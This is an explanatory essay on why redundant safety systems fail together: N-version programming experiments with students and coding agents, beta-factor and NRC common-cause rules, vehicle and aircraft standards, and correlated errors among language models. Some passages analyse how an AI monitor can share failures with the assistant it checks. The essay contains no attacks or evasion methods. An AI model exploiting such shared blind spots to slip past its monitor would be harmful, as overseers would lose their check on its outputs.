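Even a conservative calculation can be too optimistic if the test record leaves out relevant detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by intervening when a car is safe or by missing a hazard. "Fidelity" here means how much detail the record contains, in this case whether it separates the two kinds of failure.

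Knowing the kind of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after a single failure it can matter enormously. In one calculation with a very demanding target, the monitor passed about 900 billion tests before its first failure. An assessor who knew the kind of failure then needed about 10 trillion further passes to get back to 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who knew only that the monitor had failed. The better-informed assessor has to consider that a good monitor might almost never make that mistake, in which case seeing it once is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each kind of failure, no number of later passes is enough.

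Salako and Muhammad also consider tests where the outcome of one affects the chance of failure on the next. In their example, the target failure rate is one in 10,000 and the claim is that the rate is below one in 100. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent gains confidence with every pass. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, even though the system has never failed. The fall comes later if the assessor has less doubt.

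A simplified version of the earlier example shows why. The assessor again assigns a 90% probability that the system fails once in 10,000 inputs and a 10% probability that it fails just over once in 1,000. But the assessor now reserves 0.1 percentage points of that 10% for the possibility that the failures come in clusters and the whole test falls between them. For example, a car monitor that fails only in snow could pass any number of tests during a dry summer.

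| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 830 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 4% |

Early passes are mainly evidence against the bad system whose failures are spread out. But even a good system that fails once in 10,000 inputs would almost certainly have failed by test 100,000, so a run that long without a failure is best explained by all the tests having taken place in the quiet period. The fleet with a shared cause of failure could look reliable for a month for the same reason.

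The collapse in confidence is a worst case, because it assumes a prior that gives no weight to the system being much better than one failure in 10,000. If an assessor could justify giving that possibility some weight, confidence would not fall to zero. Repeating tests under the same conditions can't justify that weight. Testing the monitor in snow would address the doubt directly, because any clustered failures could then appear.

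## Whether separately written programs fail independently

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions all run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. The teams don't consult each other, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two uses from the time. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair around Gothenburg that turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

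If the versions fail independently, a majority vote among them is far more reliable than a single version. Supporters therefore argued that each version could be less reliable, and so cheaper, than a program used alone. Some also proposed testing the versions by comparing their outputs and treating agreement as correctness, so that testers wouldn't have to work out the right answers. Both ideas assume that the versions rarely make the same mistakes.

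### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different 200 for each program because using the same tests throughout could have removed faults that the programs shared.

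The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. Every input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events came once every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst passed 99.03%. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson don't give the number expected if failures were independent, but the versions' individual failure rates imply about 127. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, gives the same figure. The observed count is about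 ten times the expected number, a difference of 100 standard deviations.

Some pairs shared far more failures than that. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The Irvine version would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, even though their programmers worked some 3,000 miles apart.

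Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and their preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved two or more programs. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. One fault came from the programmers' incomplete understanding of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 180° if that point is between the other two and 0° if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

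A shared mistake didn't always produce shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused each of their programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed together on only eight inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

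The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the experiment had measured a careless way of writing programs. The programmers were students doing coursework, nobody had imposed a development standard on them, and 200 tests were too few. The task was also small, with a six-page specification that left little room for the versions to differ. Avizienis and his colleagues had run a flight-control study with a 64-page specification and stricter rules. They found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, and one more pair among the faults found in later testing. They expected a similar process would have removed most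 of the faults in the launch programs.

Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only decided which programs were admitted to the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own programs before then. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 0.6% in a later NASA study and 27% in an earlier UCLA one (though the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard). The greater length of the flight-control specification was not evidence of greater diversity, because it dictated algorithms and variables that the programmers could otherwise have chosen.

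The launch-program researchers' most important answer to their critics was that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. A vote compares the versions' outputs, and in the launch programs, faults that looked unrelated had often made versions fail on the same inputs. The published flight-control results did not include how often the versions failed, alone or together, so they could neither confirm nor refute independence. The NASA study did test independence, using 20 versions produced by a process close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics took part, and the researchers again rejected independence.

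The evidence about students is weaker. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience, but this is a single case. The UCLA studies also used students, so they could not show that professionals would do better.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a different reason for caution about the size of the effect. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions holds. When one condition is true, the answer is "yes" even if the program gets another condition wrong, so a mistake in one condition can show only when all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version. If the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time, two unrelated mistakes will produce joint failures about ten times as often as independence predicts. The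 launch specification contains many steps of this kind, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case.

This masking can't account for all the dependence. The NASA program had little room for it, yet according to Bishop, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate only to a quarter of a single version's. Most of this shortfall came from misunderstandings of the problem and the specification. A later flight-control experiment, with tighter rules and much more acceptance testing, achieved a 13-fold improvement. That supports the critics' point about process, but the experiment did not show that its versions failed independently.

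### Why shared difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show how programmers who never communicate can still write versions of a program that fail on the same inputs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. It measures how difficult that input is for the people who might write the program.

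Suppose an operator picks two versions at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives the joint failure rate, E[θ²], where E means the average over inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so if versions failed independently, an average pair would fail together at a rate of E[θ]². The actual rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult.

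For example, suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and no version fails on the rest. The average version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005² of inputs, or one in 40,000. But two randomly chosen versions both fail, on average, on a quarter of the hard inputs. That is one input in 400, or 100 times as many.

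The table gives four cases with the same average failure rate of 0.5%. Only the spread of difficulty changes.

| Share of inputs that cause failures | Share of versions that fail on them | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

When half of all versions fail on the hard inputs, a majority vote among three is no more reliable than a single version. When 80% fail, the vote is less reliable than a single version, and adding more versions makes it even less reliable.

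Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed for a reliable vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and the average version fails on one input in 5,000. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough for a vote that fails less than once in a billion inputs, but the variation in difficulty raises the number needed to 17.

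The formula describes an average over all the pairs an operator might have picked. A particular pair could never fail together, so the formula can't replace a joint test of the systems a company has bought. Separate pass rates can't replace one either, because they estimate E[θ] but not the variance. The variance term is the kind of dependence that Jo and colleagues removed when they adjusted for question difficulty.

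### Versions from different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from one pool of programmers, who find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover teams that work by different methods. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities for versions written by methods A and B, then

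P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which half its versions fail. If the two sets don't overlap, versions from A and B never fail together. The pair does better than independence only if fewer than one in 100 of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. If one in ten are, joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts.

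Bishop and colleagues found negative dependence between individual faults in two programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. One program's fault could only turn an output to 1 when it should have been 0, and the other's could only do the reverse. The two faults could therefore never make both programs wrong about the same output at once.

Negative dependence is harder to count on across whole programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says the covariance is probably not negative, and describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. The algebra guarantees only that a mixed pair, with one version from method A and one from method B, fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. A mixed pair can still do worse than two versions from the better method. If A's versions fail on 10% of a set of hard inputs and B's on 90%,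 a mixed pair fails together nine times as often as two from A. Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment had the same problem when the different model, ministral-8b, was also the weaker one.

### Whether dependent versions are worth having

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, cite Les Hatton's 1997 article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, for the argument that a vote among versions that don't fail independently can still improve reliability enough to be worthwhile.

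In Knight and Leveson's data, voting greatly reduced failures even though the versions did not fail independently. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the published counts imply that the average three-version vote failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Had the versions failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

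*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reaches a similar view. It finds clear evidence of some gain, but no agreement about its size and no easy way to assess how reliable a particular system is. The gain also has to be weighed against its cost, and Knight and Leveson noted that hardly anyone had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing or mathematical proof. Six of their 27 programs never failed, and any of those would have done at least as well alone as in a vote. But all 27 had passed their 200 acceptance tests, so the six could not be identified from those results.

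### The same experiment with coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. Ron and colleagues repeated the launch experiment with five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

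The agents' versions were more reliable on average than the students', and 27 of them never failed. The table compares the two experiments. The figures for a vote if versions failed independently, and the 1986 figures for an actual vote, are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
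| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | 1 | 0.3 |

A vote among three agent-written versions failed over 400 times as often as independence predicts, compared with more than 30 times for the student-written versions. The agents look less dependent than the students when measured by the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed, which was 3.7 times the predicted number for the agents and ten times for the students. That measure is misleading here because it counts an input once, however many versions fail on it. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 agent-written versions all failed on the same 419 inputs.

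Most of the 18 programs probably contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger if the points lie almost in a line. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A tester would need to run roughly 7,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

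Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which programs written with a Gemini model interpreted an ambiguous rule about angles differently from the reference program. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the programs that made it used the wrong geometry.

Changing the agent system or the programming language made only a modest difference to how often versions failed together. Among the versions that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems and about 55% of pairs in different languages. The agents often repeated a mistake across languages, much as a programmer who misunderstands circles would make the same mistake in Python and in Rust.

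Voting cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But another 5,406 contained at least two of the 18 versions with the shared fault and failed on all 419 of the shared inputs, so voting did not remove that fault. An operator can't tell which kind of group they have from the number of suppliers or languages in it.

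The experiment covers one small task, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Another run might have produced more or fewer programs with the circle mistake. The models may also have learned from much of the same text and code, which would give them a common source of error that programmers at two universities 3,000 miles apart would not have shared to the same degree.

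### Twelve models on 224 problems

A second study covers far more tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve language models 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor almost impossible. Each model wrote five solutions in each of five languages under each of three prompts. One prompt asked only for the program, another also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

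For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, and scored the difference in standard deviations. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. Sharing two gives a score of about 1.6, and sharing all three gives 3. The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

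The average rose to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise comes from the larger number of tests, because the same correlation gives a higher score when there are more tests. Some tests are also harder than others, which raises the scores even where models share no particular weakness.

Changing the model helped most. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model on ordinary tests and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Changing the language had a smaller effect, and changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03, even though one prompt asked for unusual solutions. The score also depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.80 with each other, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, averaged 2.40.

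Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes, counting a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. They also calculated each kind of group's improvement as a share of the improvement expected if programs failed independently.

| Groups of three | Share of the independent gain achieved |
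|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| More than one model | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| More than one language | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% |
| More than one prompt | 44% |

Mixing models was no more reliable than using the best one alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 in a vote, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The weaker partner again lowered the result, so a company should test its best single model before paying for a group. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models because of their cost, so the study doesn't measure how much the leading models of 2026 would gain from voting. The contest problems date from 2021 and may have been in some models' training data.

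The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different test results could have the same cause. In one problem, a program had to decide from the layout of a grid whether certain values were connected. The 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of passes and failures, but most had the same flaw: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. A tester who saw only the pass/fail records could have thought the programs were diverse, but the shared flaw could make many of them fail together on other inputs where the layout matters.

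## How safety engineering treats shared causes in software and hardware

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware faults from design faults because spare copies protect much better against random faults. A random hardware fault, such as a cracked solder joint, develops in one copy of a device while the identical copy beside it keeps working. A design fault, whether in a circuit or in a line of code, is present in every copy from the start. If the trigger reaches all the copies at once, they all fail, and replacing a failed unit with a new copy installs the same fault again.

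The first Ariane 5 rocket broke apart less than a minute into its flight in 1996 because the computer that measured its motion and an identical backup had the same design fault. Both ran software from the slower Ariane 4. When the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the program to store, both computers shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The official inquiry found that the engineers had planned only for random hardware failures, and had made each computer shut down when it detected an error on the assumption that the other would still be working.

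Hardware copies can also fail together without a design fault. A technician may miscalibrate every sensor, or parts from one bad batch may wear out at about the same time. The copies may share a power supply, or a fan whose failure overheats every circuit board in the cabinet. Digital equipment tends to increase this sharing. The NRC warns that a digital upgrade can connect functions that used to run on separate equipment and make them depend on the same networks, controllers and displays.

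### The beta factor

The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s, uses one number to add shared causes to a reliability calculation. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause which also disables the other channels. If each of two channels fails with probability p when something calls on it, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5%. The first term is then 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million, so both channels fail on about 51 demands in a million. That is about 50 times the rate expected if the channels failed independently, which is one in a million.

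| β | Joint failures per million demands, if each channel fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% (independence) | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

For two equally reliable channels that rarely fail, β is almost equal to φ, the correlation between their failures. The model therefore leads to the same conclusion as the earlier formulas, but it attributes the correlation to causes that an engineer can look for.

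Because the first term dominates, making each channel ten times more reliable while β stays at 5% makes joint failures only about ten times rarer. If the channels failed independently, joint failures would become 100 times rarer. Adding a third channel barely helps, because the basic model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

That assumption is often too pessimistic, because a leak may flood two pumps and miss the third. The alpha-factor method therefore estimates separately how often one, two, three or more components fail in the same event. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, reviewed a newer version that also accounts for the causes of the failures. The newer version's original purpose was to help the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge how much a plant operator's lapse had added to risk.

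### Estimating beta for hardware

The most direct way to estimate β is to count past failures. If records for one type of pump list 200 failures, and 10 of them had a cause that also disabled the pump's partner, β is about 5%. Few operators have enough records to do this, because joint failures are rare.

IEC 61508-6 (2010), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety electronics, provides a checklist instead. Engineers answer questions about the design and its upkeep, such as whether the channels' cables follow separate routes and whether different people maintain each channel at different times. Each answer earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β, from 0.5% to 5% for the logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for actuators such as valves. Because the points reflect expert judgement, the resulting β is a disciplined estimate,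 not a measurement.

The checklist also gives credit for frequent self-tests. When a shared fan fails, one circuit board may overheat hours before the next, and a self-test that catches the first failure gives the operator time to act. When two copies of a program fail on the same bad input, there is no such delay between the failures.

The IEC restricts the method to hardware, partly because a calculation based on random hardware failures can't account for the complexity of software.

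### Why beta transfers poorly to software

Records of past failures are less helpful for predicting failures in software than in pumps. A new pump closely resembles older pumps of the same type, so their records are useful evidence about it. Programmers normally remove a software fault once they find it, so the record of that fault describes a version that nobody uses any more.

Software also has no typical β. It is 100% for identical copies of a conventional program that receive identical inputs. For separately written programs, β depends on the pair. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed every time another did.

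Even for a single pair, β can change as developers fix faults. Suppose an assistant and its monitor each fail on 100 requests in 100,000 and share five of those failures, so β is 5%. The developers then fix 90 unshared failures in each system. Each now fails on only ten requests, five of them shared, so β has risen to 50%. An engineer who kept using 5% would expect one joint failure in 200,000 requests, when the true rate is still one in 20,000.

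Dorman (2022), then the NRC's senior staff executive, told the agency's commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of such failures in digital control systems with confidence. Dorman added that existing risk models lacked details of the software and could not compare the benefits of different design techniques. For the most safety-significant equipment, the staff would therefore not accept a numerical argument that better design had made a shared failure less likely.

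### When testing can dismiss a common cause

NRC reviewers use Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9, to judge a plant's defences against design defects that redundant digital systems share. It is guidance, so an applicant may propose another method and justify it. Its starting point is that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, digital control systems "cannot be fully tested", and engineers can't know all the ways in which they might fail. According to the NRC, such a system may be vulnerable to a common-cause failure if its redundant parts have any of the following:

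- identical requirements or designs
- identical copies of software or logic
- unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions or emergent behaviour, especially where systems are connected or share resources.

The last sign is hard to use because reviewers can't list a dependency that nobody has identified. They therefore have to treat connections as a reason to investigate. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked why a safety system that only sends data outwards should need any analysis. NRC staff replied in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that no general rule could identify the harmless connections in every possible design, and that shared information can itself cause failures.

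An applicant who finds a potential common-cause failure can dismiss it from further analysis by testing. Section B.3.1.2 of the guidance requires exhaustive tests of input sequences, logic paths and changes of mode, run on an accurate representation of the system that the plant will install. It also sets these finer conditions:

1. Testers may leave out unused inputs only if the system can force them into a defined safe state.
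2. For analogue inputs, such as a temperature signal, the tests cover every combination across the whole operating range, as well as defined conditions above and below it.
3. The testers set out the test cases in advance and check that every output is correct in every case.
4. The results account for spurious operation, in which equipment acts when nothing has called on it.

An applicant who meets all of these requirements needs no confidence interval or operational profile, because no untested case remains. But few devices are simple enough. A device with 16 on/off inputs has 65,536 input combinations, and a tester running a million tests a second could try them all in less than a tenth of a second. If the device stores earlier inputs, the tester must also try sequences of combinations. Testing every sequence of three would take about nine years at the same rate.

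The NRC accepts three other grounds for dismissal, and applicants can combine them. They can build diversity into the system, so that a defect in one part is absent from another. Each part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communication module whose failure could defeat that function, or a maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all. The NRC also cautions reviewers about a method for scoring a system's diversity. Nobody has benchmarked the method, so a good score can't be the only evidence.

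Applicants can also propose a different technique and explain why it works. The guidance mentions a watchdog timer, a device that puts equipment into a safe state if the main system stops responding. The timer must not depend on the main system's software, or one defect could disable both.

For less important equipment, applicants can rely on a qualitative assessment. They use the design's features, the quality of the development process and the equipment's operating history to argue that a shared failure is much less likely than other failures already covered in the plant's safety analysis. The NRC does not consider this less rigorous argument sufficient for systems of high safety significance, such as the reactor shutdown system.

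An application can still be approved if the applicant can't dismiss a common-cause failure, because another system, or an operator with enough time to act, may be able to perform the failed system's function. If the applicant relies on an operator, the operator's controls must connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect, since a stop button doesn't help if its signal has to pass through the computer that has stopped responding.

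The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, listed common-cause failures that software had introduced in its 2022 letter *SECY-22-0076*. They included processors that lock up silently and programs that run out of time before they complete every safety function. The committee recommended a robust architecture of independent divisions, along with manual controls that don't depend on software.

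### Assuming that the shared failure happens

Under the NRC's 1993 policy, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a substitute for it. Dorman's SECY-22-0076 (2022) proposed a risk-based alternative. The commissioners approved it with edits in May 2023, and Veil (2023) sent the staff the revised policy in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. An applicant can now avoid adding a diverse system by showing that the failure would add little risk or that other measures address it adequately.

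In the simplest version of the calculation, the analyst sets the probability of a common-cause failure in the digital system to 1 and works out how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The failure is not "risk significant" if core damage increases by less than one in a million per year and large early releases of radiation increase by less than one in 10 million per year. The applicant must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and layers of defence. Ordinary design and verification are then enough.

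Suppose that only the digital system could prevent core damage in a certain kind of accident, which happens once in 2 million years. If the system always fails, the yearly chance of core damage rises by one in 2 million, which is below the limit of one in a million. If the accident instead happens once in 100,000 years, the increase is ten times the limit. The applicant doesn't have to estimate the software's reliability, because the result depends entirely on the rest of the plant.

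The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to making this assumption part of the acceptance criteria. It argued that a probability of 1, combined with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, such as in fire analyses, could distort the results, and it asked the NRC to allow justified best estimates. The NRC staff replied that the available data did not support any best estimate. Reviewers may accept a figure below 1 if it is still conservative and the applicant justifies it. The industry had a reasonable point about cost, since pessimism can lead a plant to build a backup it doesn't need, but nobody could supply the best estimate it wanted to use instead.

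Revision 9 was still the staff's guidance in December 2025, when the NRC cited it in a proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). The rule would require designers of reactor safety systems to address common-cause failures from any source, not only latent design defects.

A presidential order of May 2025 gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations and guidance, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that would allow more risk-based alternatives to fixed requirements, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports.

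In November 2026 the NRC asked for comments on draft revisions to the guidance behind the qualitative assessment, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. The draft removes wording that seemed to prevent plant owners from making digital changes to reactor protection systems. This could lead more owners to upgrade the systems where a shared defect would matter most.

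### Dependent failures in cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft engineers also require separate evidence that components are independent. For cars, ISO 26262-9 (2018) allows a designer to split a requirement at the strictest safety level between two components and develop each to a less rigorous level. The two components must be sufficiently independent, which two copies of the same software generally are not.

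To check whether two components are independent, the analyst looks for anything that could make both fail, such as a shared power supply, a shared software module, a manufacturing error or heat. The analyst also looks for cascades, such as one program overwriting another's memory. The analysis is mainly qualitative and usually leads to a design change or an argument that the existing protection is adequate.

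Aircraft engineers follow ARP4761A (2023), guidelines from the engineering society SAE International that describe three complementary analyses. One of these, common mode analysis, begins with the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. Wherever the safety case multiplies two failure probabilities, the analyst checks whether the failures are independent. The company with the assistant and the monitor multiplied its two failure limits without this check.

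In zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of an aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They use particular risks analysis to study events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and flying engine fragments. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the damage drained all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The systems were separate and working, but their pipes ran close together in the tail. Pilots could have tested the hydraulics before every flight without discovering that one engine failure could disable all three systems.

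The car method focuses on components that a designer wants to treat as independent, while the aircraft method adds a search by place and by outside event. AI operators need both kinds of search. Two models may have learned from the same data and run in the same building, and neither comparing the models nor inspecting the building would reveal both facts.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

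ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the car industry's safety methods to AI. It covers training and test data, safety analysis of AI components, confidence in the software tools developers use, and monitoring after release. It also calls for an assurance argument, a structured case that connects safety claims to evidence.

The attention to data and tools fills a gap in the older methods. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled images can share a fault even if they have separate chips, power supplies and program code. A bug in a shared training tool could also affect both in the same way. The document is an ISO publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full international standard.

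ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, groups AI technologies by how well existing safety standards fit them. Some simple models can meet those standards without changes to the standards. Others need additional methods, and for some, no adequate methods exist yet. The report also discusses using a non-AI function to supervise an AI component or take over from it.

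### Which steps carry over to AI

The search for shared resources also applies to AI systems, but the checklist is longer. NRC reviewers can represent a system as blocks, where a block is a part whose internal failures stay inside it. If several functions use the same block, its failure can disable them all. A company whose assistant, monitor and document search all call one base model should draw that model as a single block, even if it bought three separate products. The company also needs to list the training data, the people or models that labelled it, the standing instructions and the supplier's update schedule.

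Engineers can assume that a shared failure has happened and check whether the rest of the system would contain it. This method also works for AI systems, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. For example, a hospital could suppose that all its AI medical assistants recommend ten times the correct dose on the same day. Infusion pumps would stop the overdose if they reject any dose above a limit that the pharmacy set independently. If the pharmacy took its limits from the same faulty web page as the assistants, the pumps would not stop it.

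The pump's limit is also simple enough to test thoroughly. With 500 drugs and 1,000 possible dose settings, a computer could check all 500,000 cases. The hospital then depends on a small, testable device instead of a language model that it can't verify. But the pump would still deliver the wrong drug at a permitted dose. Many harmful outputs, such as a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, have no simple limit that a device could enforce.

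The consequences can also be hard to bound. Reactor engineers know what the protection system does and can calculate how the plant would respond without it. A supplier whose general-purpose model serves millions of people can't list everything that would go wrong if every copy failed the same way. The method works best where a company gives the model a narrow job and limits what it can do.

The steps that depend on a specification work poorly for machine learning systems. To check every output, testers need to know the correct answer in every case. They can write a complete rule for whether a valve should open at a given pressure, but nobody has written one for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian or which answers to a patient's question are safe. Developers use machine learning for these tasks largely because they can't write such rules.

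Neural networks also lack design logic that a reviewer could inspect. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and see whether two programs use the same algorithm. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but they generally can't trace a requirement to a set of weights or show that a particular defect is absent. This weakens the argument from diversity, since different architectures don't guarantee different faults. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, changing the architecture made little difference to the correlation between networks' errors.

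The qualitative assessment loses much of its support for the same reasons. A careful development process is weaker evidence when developers can't trace how it produced a particular behaviour. Operating history still helps, but like a run of failure-free tests, it is evidence only about the version and uses it covers.

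## What benchmark results show about AI models failing together

Some websites that rank language models publish each model's answer to every question, so researchers can check which mistakes the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for two of these leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder questions.

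The researchers counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where each question had three wrong options, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than random picks would.

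Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third, two models that erred independently would give the same wrong answer 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). That is not far below the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to correct.

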